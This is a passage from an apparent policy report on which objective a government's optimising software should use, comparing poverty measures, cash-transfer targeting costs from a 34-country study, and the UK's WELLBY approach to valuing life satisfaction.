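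Minimising the poverty rate can even leave money unspent. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives an example in which four people live below a poverty line of $1,100 and the government has $1,000 to give them. The government spends $400 lifting the two richest of them to the line. The remaining $600 is too little to lift either of the others, so a government that judges itself by the poverty rate has no incentive to spend it. The handbook's analysis also implies that if farmers just below the line grow a crop that the poorest people buy, raising its price could reduce the poverty rate while making the poorest people poorer.

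Sen's own measure weights poor people by rank. Among 100 poor people, the poorest gets a weight of 100, the next poorest 99, and so on. The measure passes his tests, but Bourguignon and Fields found that minimising it sometimes means spending on the poorest, sometimes on the people nearest the poverty line, and sometimes on a mixture of the two. It would also be awkward to use in software, because correcting one household's record could change the weights of many others.

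The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke formula avoids this problem because each person's contribution depends only on their own consumption. National poverty is then the population-weighted average of regional poverty, so if poverty falls in one region and stays the same in the others, the national figure must fall too. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) recall in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* that the idea came from work on food poverty in Kenya, for which Thorbecke wanted an alternative to Sen's ranks. He weighted each shortfall by its own size, which gives the squared gap.

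Some people still defend the poverty rate because almost anyone can understand it, and the United Nations uses it for its goal of ending extreme poverty. Crossing the line may also matter in itself if, for example, it means a family can afford clothes decent enough for a job interview. Fields and Bourguignon later proposed a compromise that adds a fixed penalty for being poor to a measure with an exponent above 1. That seems reasonable if the line marks a real threshold in people's lives, but most lines, including $3.00 per person a day, don't.

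All of these measures also fall when a poor person dies. The economist Ravi Kanbur asked whether that should count as a reduction in poverty. He and Diganta Mukherjee proposed that people who die early should stay in the data until they would have reached a normal age of death, counted at the low income they would probably have had. Foster and colleagues find the idea attractive but hard to apply, because it requires estimating how long each person would have lived and on what income. For a system that chooses between cash and health care, a cruder safeguard may be enough, such as a separate limit on deaths.

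### Choosing transfers without seeing consumption

Governments do not know everyone's consumption. National surveys typically cover between 0.001% and 0.01% of the population, and surveying everyone would be expensive and would give people a reason to understate what they have. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from four American universities, examines how well a government could reduce poverty using only facts it can check, such as household size, roofing material and livestock.

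They write y for a person's consumption, x for the facts the government can check about the household, and t(x) for the transfer it pays to a household with those facts. With a budget of B per person, the government chooses the rule t to

minimise E[L(y + t(x))] subject to E[t(x)] ≤ B,

where E is again the average over the population and L, the loss, is the poverty that remains at a given level of consumption after the transfer. For the rate, the loss is 1 below the line and 0 above it. For the gap, it is the remaining shortfall. A proxy means test, by contrast, usually pays a fixed amount to everyone whose predicted consumption falls below a cutoff. Its predictions may be accurate, but nothing in the method ensures that the payments reduce poverty as much as possible.

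The researchers call a rule weakly equitable if, when the budget grows, any kind of household that is still poorer than another after the first payments gets at least as much of the extra money as the other does. They prove two results about which losses produce such rules. Both use convex losses, where each extra dollar reduces the loss by no more than the dollar before it.

- If a loss is not convex, there is always some population in which the best rule is unfair to the poorest. This covers the poverty rate, because extra dollars achieve nothing until one of them carries the person over the line.
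- If the loss is the poverty gap, the squared gap or any other Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measure with an exponent of 1 or more, the best rule is weakly equitable in every population. The same holds for smooth losses in which each extra dollar helps strictly less than the last.

Bourguignon and Fields found that a dollar reduces the poverty gap equally whichever poor person receives it, but when it is uncertain who is poor, minimising the gap favours the poorest. A dollar reduces the gap only if the person who gets it is still poor at that point, so the next dollar is best given to the kind of household most likely to be below the line.

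This leads to a simple rule in which the government picks a percentage, say 5%, and pays each kind of household just enough that no more than 5% of them remain poor. Suppose the poverty line is $2.15. If 5% of families with thatched roofs live on less than $0.95 per person, each such family gets $1.20 per person. If 5% of families with tin roofs and a bicycle live on less than $1.75 per person, each gets $0.40 per person. Families with a refrigerator get nothing if fewer than 5% of them are already poor. The government then lowers the percentage until it has spent the whole budget. The rule that minimises the poverty gap therefore also minimises the highest remaining poverty rate among the kinds of household the government can tell apart.

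### Testing the rules in 34 countries

To test these rules, the researchers used household surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live. They looked for countries that had either a poverty rate above 10% or more than 1% of the world's poor, and that also had a good public survey with at least 1,000 poor households. Poverty rates in the sample range from 1% in Mexico to 84% in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

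For each country they used between 40 and 420 facts of the kind that existing proxy means tests collect. They left out income because it is hard to verify, and ethnicity, religion and caste because using them would be ethically and politically contentious. They trained neural networks on a random 60% of each survey, set transfers for the other 40%, and only then looked at what those households consumed. They also wrote down the procedure beforehand, so that they could not keep adjusting it until the results looked good. Malawi was an exception because they had tried out their methods there, but its estimated benefits from targeting were among the lowest in the sample.

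Rules that minimised the poverty gap cut the poverty rate at least as cheaply as rules designed to minimise the rate itself, and slightly more cheaply when transfers could vary from household to household.

The explanation is that the two methods require different estimates. To minimise the gap, the software has to estimate, for each kind of household, the consumption level that a given percentage fall below. To minimise the rate, it has to estimate how many people are just under the line, so that it can find where one more dollar will lift the most people above it. The second estimate is much harder to make from a few thousand households, and its errors shrink more slowly as the survey grows. The researchers also had to give the rate-minimising software fewer facts, but the gap-minimising software did almost as well when they restricted it to the same facts.

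If the government knew the exact distribution of consumption for each kind of household, minimising the poverty rate directly would lower it at least as much as minimising any other measure. The result therefore depends on today's surveys and methods. Better data might make minimising the rate cheaper, but would also make it easier for the software to identify people just below the poverty line.

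### What it would cost

The researchers estimate that reducing the poverty rate at the $2.15 line from 13% overall to 1% in each of the 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year. The table compares this with other ways of reaching the same target. The figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages the researchers report.

| Way of setting transfers | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Perfect information about everyone's consumption | $52 billion |
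| Amounts that vary with household facts, chosen to minimise the gap | $211 billion |
| One transfer size per country, for eligible households only | about $293 billion |
| Amounts based only on where people live | about $306 billion |
| The same payment to everyone in a country, set to reach the target | about $370 billion |
| A universal basic income of $2.15 a day | about $1,100 billion |

Imperfect information thus makes the policy 4.0 times as expensive as it would be if the government could see what everyone consumes. These results suggest that the total poverty gap, which reports on global poverty often quote as the cost of ending poverty, is far too low an estimate of that cost. The gap-minimising rule still costs only 19% as much as the basic income.

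Simpler rules cost more. Paying one fixed amount to every eligible household adds 39% to the cost, and using only geography adds 45%. Some governments may think geography is worth the extra money, since people can misreport their livestock more easily than their district.

The size of the payment matters more than the choice of algorithm. A proxy means test performed about as well as the other fixed-payment rule when the researchers used the data to set the amount. Existing programmes typically pay around a fifth of what poor people consume. With payments of that size, no budget could reduce the poverty rate very much, because few recipients got enough to reach the poverty line.

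In Togo, using satellite images instead of household facts raised the cost by 18%, while adding the images to the household facts cut it by 6%. Using satellite images alone would avoid the expense of a questionnaire, but the questionnaire would cost about $16 million and save $272 million in transfers.

The cost of reaching the target varies widely between countries, from 1.3 to 14.7 times the poverty gap. The ratio tends to be highest where poverty is rare and poor people are hard to find. Where most people are poor, paying everybody costs little more than targeting. Burundi would need to spend 89% of its GDP, while India would need about 0.5%. The average is 16%, so many of these countries could not pay for the policy alone. The researchers extended the estimates to the rest of the world and put the cost of reducing the global poverty rate to 1% at $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world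 GDP.

All of these figures use the old $2.15 poverty line. Changing only the definition of poverty, to the new $3.00 line, raises the cost for the 34 countries by 64%, to $347 billion. This is a larger increase than the government would face from switching to a single transfer size or to geographic targeting.

### The assumptions behind the costs

The researchers assume that each dollar given to a household raises what it could consume by a dollar. If the household saves some of the money, they take this as a sign that saving is at least as good for it as spending. This is a sensible simplification, but a household that saves its transfer can remain below the poverty line in the next survey.

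They also assume that the transfers do not change what people earn or consume from other sources. Reviews of existing programmes find that recipients tend to work and earn slightly more, which would make the policy cheaper than estimated. There is less evidence on whether people would change their behaviour to qualify. A study in Indonesia found little sign of this, but people would have more to gain by qualifying under the policies that the researchers propose. In Togo, the best single payment was $1.59 per person per day, and a family offered that much might well put off replacing its roof in order to qualify.

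The policy could also affect prices and exchange rates. Aid to these countries averages about 7% of their GDP, and the policy would require 16%. An inflow that large might push up the local currency and hurt exporters. On the other hand, one study of cash transfers in rural Kenya estimated that village economies grew by $2.50 for every dollar paid in. The researchers leave out both effects.

Timing may be the most practical difficulty. The researchers observe each household's consumption and other characteristics in the same survey, but a ministry would learn its rule from one year's data and apply it in later years. Many households cross the poverty line from year to year, so the rule would lose accuracy unless the ministry kept running new surveys. Surveys are cheap compared with the transfers. Cutting the training data by a tenth raised the cost of transfers by 1%, so the researchers suspect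 that larger surveys would save more than they cost.

### Is a line enough?

Any poverty line is somewhat arbitrary. If the aim is to minimise the poverty gap, meaning the total shortfall below the line, then with a line of $3.00 an extra dollar counts as one cent of progress for someone on $2.99 and as nothing for someone on $3.01, although their lives are practically the same. The researchers share this concern, but they found that minimising the gap sacrificed very little total welfare in their data.

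A ministry can also check whether its choice between two programmes depends on the poverty line. It calculates the poverty rate that each programme would leave at every line from zero up to the highest plausible one. It includes the very low lines because a programme could have the lower rate at every plausible line and still leave the poorest people much worse off. If one programme never has the higher rate, it never has the higher poverty gap or squared gap either. Foster and colleagues describe a stronger result by the economist Anthony Atkinson, which is that the same programme also does at least as well on every other continuous measure that adds up individual poverty and rises when a poor person's income falls. If each programme has the lower rate at some lines, the better choice can depend on the line and the measure, so the ministry has to choose both.

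The other objection is that poverty means more than low consumption. A family may consume $4 a day and have no clean water, no school nearby and no doctor. Money may not help them much if nobody sells what they lack. A consumption measure can in principle cover many kinds of goods, but *The framework*, a chapter on measuring multidimensional poverty, points out that such a measure converts them all into one unit, with market prices as the weights. It therefore tends to leave out anything that has no price.

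Multidimensional measures deal with this by counting deprivations directly. In the method that Sabina Alkire and James Foster proposed in 2007, the ministry sets a minimum for each dimension, such as six years of schooling or a safe source of water. It then decides how many deprivations make a person poor, and it can give some more weight. Suppose there are five items with equal weight and anyone who lacks at least two counts as poor. If 30% of the population are poor and they lack half of the items on average, the simplest version of the index is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The index falls when a poor person gains any item they lacked, so unlike the poverty rate, it reflects how badly off poor people are.

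In 2007 Mexico gave its social policy evaluation council, CONEVAL, the job of developing a multidimensional poverty measure for monitoring and for allocating central government funds. The law specified which dimensions the measure had to include.

However, the cutoff brings back some of the bias towards helping less deprived people first. In the example above, giving one item to a person who lacks all five reduces their contribution from five deprivations to four. Giving one item to a person who lacks exactly two reduces their contribution from two to zero, because they no longer count as poor and the index excludes the item they still lack. If both items cost the same, an optimiser will therefore help the less deprived person first. The ministry can remove this bias by counting anyone with at least one deprivation as poor, but in many countries that would include most of the population.

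## Defining and measuring happiness

To measure happiness, officials have to ask people how they feel, which they don't need to do to measure what a family consumes. The same person may give quite different answers to different questions about happiness, so a ministry that wants to maximise it must first choose which kind of happiness it means.

### What surveys ask

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked adults four questions about their wellbeing since 2011. People answer each on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". The questions cover the three kinds of measure that HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) distinguishes.

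- Life satisfaction is a judgement of one's life as a whole. The ONS asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?"
- Sense of purpose is how far people feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile.
- Momentary feeling is mood. The ONS asks people how happy they felt yesterday and, separately, how anxious.

Daily emotions, a sense of purpose and life satisfaction can differ within the same person. A nurse on a cancer ward may feel anxious on most days, find her work deeply worthwhile and be fairly satisfied with her life. If a ministry set its software to minimise anxiety, the software would recommend moving her to a quieter job.

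The ONS still publishes results for all four questions, as in *Quarterly personal well-being statistics, August 2026* (2026). The survey behind them samples more than 300,000 people a year, but it excludes children under 16 and people living in prisons or care homes. A system trained only on this survey would have no data on the well-being of some of the people who depend most on the state.

### Why governments chose life satisfaction

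Analysts use life satisfaction partly because more surveys include it than any rival measure, which lets them compare the effect of a job with the effect of a park. Barrington-Leigh (2018) notes in *A critique of the econometrics of happiness* that both the OECD and the US National Academies recommend the scale from 0 to 10. Many analysts also prefer life satisfaction because people seem to consider their moods when they answer, as well as how their lives compare with their hopes and with other people's lives.

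Another reason is that willingness to pay depends on people's predictions of what will make them happy, which are often wrong. A life satisfaction study instead compares the answers of people who have had an experience, such as losing a job, with those of similar people who have not. Respondents don't have to guess how unemployment would feel, and the survey doesn't have to mention it.

The life satisfaction question misses some effects. A trip to the cinema is unlikely to change how people rate their whole lives unless they are asked that evening, so HM Treasury suggests momentary measures for brief pleasures. Missing small changes in risk is a more serious problem. If a council fits smoke alarms that cut each resident's chance of dying in a fire by 1 in 100,000, nobody's answer will change, and an optimiser that counted only survey answers would give the alarms a score of zero. It would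 have to count deaths separately.

### The WELLBY

Researchers at the London School of Economics coined the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so that analysts could add up effects on happiness. The formula is

WELLBYs = number of people × average change in life satisfaction × years.

Suppose a befriending service raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 lonely people by an average of 0.2 points for a year. It produces 1,000 × 0.2 × 1 = 200 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, so the service is worth £2.6 million, or between £2.0 million and £3.2 million.

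A ministry with a fixed budget and happiness as its only aim can rank services by WELLBYs per pound and fund them in that order until the money runs out, without setting a price for a WELLBY. The economists Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, among others, want governments to make most of their choices this way. MacLennan and Stead (2021) reviewed the options for the Treasury in their *Wellbeing discussion paper*. They thought the method could work in some areas of spending, but set it aside because it would have meant changing how the government allocates its whole budget. Officials need a price when they want to compare happiness with benefits that they measure in pounds, such as shorter journeys.

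### Where the £13,000 comes from

The Treasury's figure is the midpoint of two estimates.

The lower figure starts from the value the government already places on a year of life in full health, which is £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their life satisfaction at about 8 on average. To convert a healthy year into points of life satisfaction, the officials also needed the level at which a person would be indifferent between living and dying. One small British survey put it at around 2. The officials thought this too high, because many more people give answers of 2 or below than take their own lives, and assumed 1. A healthy year is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs, and one WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023.

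The argument from suicide is weak, since people may go on living for the sake of their children or in the hope that things will improve. However, the choice of indifference level makes little difference to the value of a WELLBY, which would be about £11,700 at a level of 2.

The higher estimate comes from an experiment by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, in which 282 people in the UK each made ten choices between two options. Fujiwara used the choices to estimate β, which is how many points life satisfaction rises when the logarithm of income rises by 1. For someone with income M, a small extra amount m adds β × m ÷ M points, so the price of a point is M ÷ β. Fujiwara's β was 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the officials multiplied it by 11/7 to get 1.96 on the 0 to 10 scale. With average earnings of £30,673, the price is £30,673 ÷ 1.96, or about £15,600.

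The 11/7 is the ratio of the numbers of possible answers on the two scales. But a 1-to-7 scale has six steps and a 0-to-10 scale has ten, so 10/6 would arguably be a better conversion. It would lower this estimate to about £14,700 and the midpoint to about £12,400.

The choice of evidence matters far more than either of these details. MacLennan and Stead list several other estimates of β, and this table shows the prices calculated from them with the same formula.

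| Evidence on income and life satisfaction | β on the 0 to 10 scale | Implied price of a WELLBY |
|---|---|---|
| Choice experiment in the UK | 1.96 | £15,600 |
| Small lottery wins in the UK, short run | 1.7 | £18,000 |
| Large lottery wins in Sweden, long run | 0.35 to 0.50 | £61,000 to £88,000 |
| British adults followed from age 34 to 42 | 0.13 | £236,000 |

The last estimate is the least reliable, because income and happiness can affect each other. The Swedish study is stronger, since chance decides who wins a lottery. The officials still rejected it for the Treasury's purposes because cost-benefit analysis is about what people would sacrifice, and lottery winners do not have to give anything up. The wins were also over $100,000, much larger than the effects of most policies. The officials also objected that the study would make one point of life satisfaction for one year worth more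 than the government's value for a year of healthy life.

These are good reasons if the aim is to fit happiness into existing cost-benefit analysis, but they are less persuasive for a ministry that wants to maximise happiness itself. The lottery studies measure how money changed people's satisfaction, while the choice experiment depends on people's predictions. One reason for using life satisfaction was that people predict badly. If the Swedish figures are right, an extra £13,000 would add only about 0.12 to 0.18 points to the life satisfaction of someone on average earnings. Software that treated £13,000 of extra income as equal to one WELLBY would then greatly overrate money.

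Evidence from losses suggests a lower monetary value for life satisfaction than evidence from gains. MacLennan and Stead cite a study in which losing about £9,000 lowered life satisfaction by one point for a year, which implies a value of £10,246 in 2019 prices. Losses may lower satisfaction more than equal gains raise it, in which case no single value can be right for both.

### Why every point has the same price

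The Treasury's conversion is linear, so a gain of 0.4 points is worth 0.4 × £13,000 = £5,200, whoever receives it. An alternative is to use the logarithm in Fujiwara's estimate. As people get richer, each extra pound adds less to their satisfaction, so the money needed to make up for a loss of satisfaction grows faster than the loss. The two methods give different answers when the same total change falls on one person or on seven. The table uses Fujiwara's estimate for both, at average earnings.

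| Change in life satisfaction | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| One person loses 0.7 points | £11,000 | £13,200 |
| Seven people lose 0.1 points each | £11,000 | £11,200 |
| One person gains 0.7 points | £11,000 | £9,200 |
| Seven people gain 0.1 points each | £11,000 | £10,700 |

MacLennan and Stead saw no reason for society to give a loss more weight, or a gain less, because it falls on one person. The pattern in the last column comes entirely from the value of money. They also wanted a method that analysts could apply without knowing each person's starting income, and that gives the same total effect for several policies in any order. The second property is useful for software that makes thousands of small decisions in sequence. For changes larger than 0.5 points, they recommend checking the result with the logarithmic version.

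A flat price also gives no extra weight to people whose lives are going badly. Whether it should depends on how to add up happiness across people, which is a separate question from how to measure it.

HM Treasury tells analysts to update the £13,000 for a later year by multiplying it by the ratio of that year's prices to 2019 prices, and then by the same ratio for real GDP per person, raised to the power 1.3. This exponent is the η used in the Green Book's income weights. If prices had risen by 20% since 2019 and real GDP per person by 10%, the figure would be about £17,700. The GDP adjustment is included because richer people will pay more for the same gain in satisfaction.

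### The guidance after the 2026 Green Book

The Green Book of February 2026 defines the WELLBY but gives no value for it. The UK government instead refers analysts to the 2021 wellbeing guidance, so the standard value remains £13,000 in 2019 prices. In June 2026 an MP asked Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she replied that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing, and she promised a meeting with a minister but no update. HM Treasury's notes on the October revision also mention no change to the guidance.

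Departments have used the method to make some large claims. OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* cites a 2022 government strategy which estimated that raising the least satisfied quarter of places to the national average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion. The range seems to come entirely from the price put on each WELLBY, since both ends correspond to about 5.7 million WELLBYs. However, the World Wellbeing Movement's *Wellbeing and the Budget*, published in October 2026, criticises departments for applying the guidance in a "limited and inconsistent way". The movement campaigns for wider use of such measures, but its criticism suggests that the WELLBY is still far from being the government's objective function.

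### Are the steps equal?

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that going from 3 to 4 on the life satisfaction scale is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Nobody can check this directly, because the survey shows only the order of the answers. If the true steps are uneven, comparing averages can rank two groups in the wrong order.

Suppose three people rate their happiness after using each of two services. They answer 6, 6 and 6 after service A, and 2, 7 and 8 after service B, so service A has the higher average, 6 against 5.67. Now suppose each step up the scale represents a larger increase in happiness than the one before, with true happiness equal to the square of the answer. Service B then has the higher average, 39 against 36, even though squaring keeps the answers in the same order.

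The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that this problem affects some of the best-known findings in happiness research. As *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) explains, they proved that it also affects the models statisticians had hoped would avoid it, which treat the answers as an ordering and estimate the happiness behind them. These models cannot rank the average happiness of two groups without an assumption about the spacing of the answers or about how happiness is distributed.

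One reply is to compare medians, the answers of the person in the middle. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that stretching the scale never changes who is in the middle, so the ranking of medians stays the same. Many published results therefore still hold when stated in terms of medians, but medians make a poor objective for a ministry. In the example, service B has the higher median, 7 against 6, and its median would stay at 7 even if the person who answered 2 fell to 0. Unlike WELLBYs, medians for different groups also cannot be added up into a national total.

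The steps on a satisfaction scale seem to be roughly equal in practice. A 2022 study by Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people over time in three countries. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If the step from 3 to 4 were really five times as large as the step from 7 to 8, we would expect to see that difference in people's behaviour. The evidence is indirect, because the chance of leaving might not rise evenly with unhappiness.

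It also matters how uneven the steps between answers would have to be before a finding reversed. Some findings cannot reverse. If the answers after one service are 6, 7 and 8, and after another 5, 7 and 8, the first service scores higher under any spacing that keeps the answers in order. For *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur assembled WellBase, a database of published wellbeing studies, to assess the risk of reversal across the field. The studies they list use scales with 4 to 11 possible answers, so converting them all into WELLBYs requires caution. A ministry can assess this risk for its own programmes by scoring them again with wider steps at the bottom of the scale and then at the top. If a mild adjustment changes the ranking, the data are not enough to choose between the programmes.

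### Do people use the scale in the same way?

Two people who feel the same may give different numbers when they rate their happiness. In a large Canadian health survey, Barrington-Leigh found that answers bunch at 0, 5 and 10. Some people seem to simplify the scale to bad, middling and good, and how people use it varies with their cognitive ability. Because education and income are related to that ability, the bunching distorts estimates of their effects on happiness. After correcting for it, Barrington-Leigh found larger effects for both than standard methods suggest.

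If someone only ever answers 5 or 10, a modest improvement may leave their score unchanged or raise it by five points. These errors partly cancel out over thousands of people, but not for a single claimant.

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and co-authors tested scale use more directly in 2023. They gave about 3,350 Americans calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing, so any difference in the ratings must come from how people use the scale. They found substantial differences related to demographic characteristics, and correcting for these differences changed some standard results.

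The usual defence of satisfaction scores is that a fixed habit of answering high or low cancels out when researchers measure changes. A person who always answers one point too low does so both before and after a programme, so the measured gain is still correct. Random assignment has a similar effect, because it puts about as many of these people in each group. The defence fails if the programme changes how people use the scale. Therapy, for example, might teach patients to judge their lives less harshly. The defence also doesn't apply to a system that ranks people by satisfaction, where a habit of answering low would move someone up the queue.

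### Getting used to things

HM Treasury cites evidence that people adapt to promotions, divorce, regular medical treatment and, once basic needs are met, higher incomes. But their satisfaction stays low for as long as they are out of work, and they do not seem to get used to noise or disagreeable working conditions. The benefits of volunteering also last, as do those of cognitive behavioural therapy for mild to moderate depression.

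For a programmer, the main problem with adaptation is that the measured effect depends on when people are surveyed. Suppose a service raises satisfaction by 0.5 points in the first year, and the effect halves every year after that. Over five years it produces 0.97 WELLBYs per person. If the ministry surveyed people only in the first year and assumed the effect would last, it would record 2.5 and overestimate the benefit by a factor of 2.6. Follow-up surveys can correct this, but they cost money and delay the result.

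Adaptation also raises a moral objection, related to Amartya Sen's worry about people who have lowered their hopes. If people adjust to losing the use of their legs but not to traffic noise, a happiness maximiser may spend money on quieter roads instead of wheelchairs. Defenders of the happiness approach reply that rich people adapt to their good fortune too, so taking money from them reduces their happiness less than one would expect, and the case for redistribution is about as strong as before. This answers the objection for rich and poor, but not for the choice between wheelchairs and quieter roads, where people adapt to only one of the hardships. Some defenders accept this and say that hardships people never get used to, such as chronic pain, should have priority.

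### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since the Second World War, although the country had grown much richer. If this pattern, known as the Easterlin paradox, holds generally, raising everyone's income is a poor way to raise happiness.

The most common explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Suppose life satisfaction depends on

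β × (log of own income − θ × log of average income),

where θ runs from 0, for people who ignore everyone else, to 1, for people who care only about their relative position. With β at 0.5, doubling everybody's income would raise satisfaction by 0.35 points if θ is 0, by 0.17 if it is 0.5 and not at all if it is 1.

Comparisons like these can bias the results of even a well-run trial. For example, a programme might raise the incomes of 100 people by half in a town of 1,000 where everyone started with the same income. With β and θ both at 0.5, researchers who compared recipients with their neighbours would find a difference of 0.2 points and credit the programme with about 20 WELLBYs a year. But the programme also raises the town's average income by 5%, which slightly lowers everyone's satisfaction, so the true total is only about 8. Comparing the two groups doesn't reveal this loss because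 it affects both equally. HM Treasury acknowledges that its price for a WELLBY ignores such effects. Other kinds of help can benefit people who don't receive them. For instance, treating one partner's poor mental health may make the other partner happier as well.

Economists still dispute the Easterlin paradox. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that happiness had risen with national income in many countries, though not in the United States. Easterlin replied that the link fades over longer periods. Bond and Lang also showed that the paradox is among the findings that depend on the spacing of the happiness scale. A ministry would be unwise to assume that growth does nothing for happiness, but it should still measure what happens to people who do not receive a grant as well as to those who do.

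### How well can software predict life satisfaction?

An automated system might try to find unhappy people without asking them, as a proxy means test looks for poor people without measuring their consumption. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether this could work. It uses surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the United States between 2010 and 2018.

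They compared ordinary linear regression, the standard method, with two kinds of machine learning built from decision trees. A decision tree repeatedly splits people into groups, for example by health and then by income, and uses the average satisfaction of each final group as the prediction for its members. A random forest averages many such trees. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They trained the models on 80% of the people and tested them on the other 20%, according to the study's first version, *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022).

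The researchers first gave the models a standard list of facts, such as age, income, health and marital status. Then they added nearly everything else in the surveys, which came to 67 variables in the American data and around 450 in each of the others. They left out mental health and any other question about wellbeing. The table gives the share of the variation in life satisfaction that the models explained among people whose data had not been used to train them.

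| Survey | Standard facts, regression | Standard facts, gradient boosting | All facts, regression | All facts, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10% | 13% | 28% | 32% |
| UK | 13% | 13% | 22% | 24% |
| United States | 12% | 14% | 27% | 28% |

More data helped much more than better algorithms. Gradient boosting was always the best method, but its advantage over regression was small, and the tree-based methods took about 100 times as long to run. Neural networks typically did no better than regression. Oparina and colleagues conclude that survey data of this kind can explain at most about 30% of the variation in people's answers. Even a perfect model could not reach 100%, because people give somewhat different answers when asked the same question twice. The 30% is roughly half of what is predictable in principle.

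*Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures* found a similar limit among students in eight cultural contexts. Machine learning explained 33.6% of the variation in life satisfaction with 37 predictors, and 31.2% with the best five.

*Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports 93.8% accuracy for a model that sorts people into categories instead of predicting a score. Accuracy can be misleading when most people are in the same category. If 93 out of 100 people are satisfied, a program that labels everyone satisfied will be right 93% of the time but will never identify a dissatisfied person. The same model scored 73% on the macro F1-score, which counts each category equally. Language models given the data as sentences did about equally well.

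### Targeting people and evaluating programmes

A model that explains 30% of the variation is of some use for finding unhappy people, but it makes many mistakes. Suppose a ministry wants to reach the least satisfied tenth of the population and offers help to the tenth with the lowest predictions. If satisfaction followed a bell curve, about 35% of those chosen would belong to the least satisfied tenth. With the standard list of facts, which explains about 13% of the variation, the figure would be about 24%. Choosing at random would give 10%. Real answers are more lopsided than a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide.

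Achieving the better of these two results would also require facts that benefits offices do not usually have. In the British and German surveys, the strongest predictors included how much people worry, their health and the quality of their relationships. Many claimants would object to a government collecting such facts to estimate their happiness. Asking them directly how satisfied they are would be simpler, but they may not answer honestly once money depends on their answers.

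Evaluating a programme is much easier, because errors about individuals tend to average out. Suppose answers typically vary by about 2 points from person to person, and the ministry randomly assigns 1,000 people to the befriending service and 1,000 to a comparison group. A gain of 0.2 points would be too small to see in one person's answers, but a trial of this size would probably detect it. The estimate would still be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.38 points. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the service would be worth between £0.3 million and £4.9 million. That range is much wider than the one produced by the Treasury's uncertainty about the price, so a ministry with money for research would do better to spend it on larger trials than on refining the £13,000 figure.

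Comparisons without random assignment can produce badly wrong estimates. MacLennan and Stead mention early studies that valued one cinema visit at about £50, probably in part because they overstated the effect of one-off events. The Treasury therefore wants analysts to put a price on an effect only when they have good evidence that the policy caused it. Even an accurate predictive model does not provide that evidence. For example, people with close friends may be more satisfied, but this does not show that a friendship scheme would make other people more satisfied.

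### Do people want only happiness?

Even a perfect measure of happiness would leave out things that people care about for other reasons. In a 2012 study, Benjamin, Heffetz and co-authors described pairs of options, such as a job with better pay and one that allowed more sleep, and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers usually agreed, but the differences were systematic. People's sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status all helped explain their choices, even after accounting for their own predicted happiness.

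The same researchers later asked 561 American medical students about a real choice they had just made, their ranking of hospital training posts. The students' rankings and their expected happiness implied different trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige. Expected life satisfaction came closer to their choices than expected momentary happiness did, which is another reason to favour the life satisfaction question that governments settled on.

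People who want happiness to be the only goal reply that freedom and purpose matter because lives without them go badly, and that satisfaction surveys already reflect this. They also argue that our preference for reality over pleasant illusion is weaker than we think. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether we would plug into a machine that gave us any experience we wanted, and many people say no. But someone already in the machine might well prefer to stay if the only alternative were solitary confinement in a rat-infested cell.

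The findings on family are less of a problem for these defenders than they seem. A mother who gives up some of her own happiness for her son's still treats happiness as a goal, and a total that includes them both will count his gain. The findings on purpose and control are harder to explain. The students may have misjudged what would make them happy, but it is hard to believe that everyone who knowingly accepts a less happy life for their work is making a mistake.

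A ministry could measure a programme's effect on people's sense of purpose as well as on their life satisfaction. The UK's Office for National Statistics already asks people whether they find what they do worthwhile. An automated system optimising for both would still need a weight for each.

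## Adding up across people

Suppose a ministry measures welfare by life satisfaction, and its software can predict every resident's score under each possible budget. The ministry still cannot tell which budget is best, because almost any change raises some people's scores and lowers others'. It needs a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's scores into one number. Which formula it can justify depends on what it knows about how one person's welfare compares with another's.

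### When the ministry knows only rankings

The least demanding method would use only the order in which each person ranks the options. Suppose three residents rank a clinic, a bus route and a cash grant, from best to worst:

- Ana: clinic, bus route, cash grant
- Ben: bus route, cash grant, clinic
- Cara: cash grant, clinic, bus route

Two of the three prefer the clinic to the bus route, two prefer the bus route to the grant, and two prefer the grant to the clinic. Every option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others. If software compared two options at a time and kept the winner, it would end up with whichever option it considered last.

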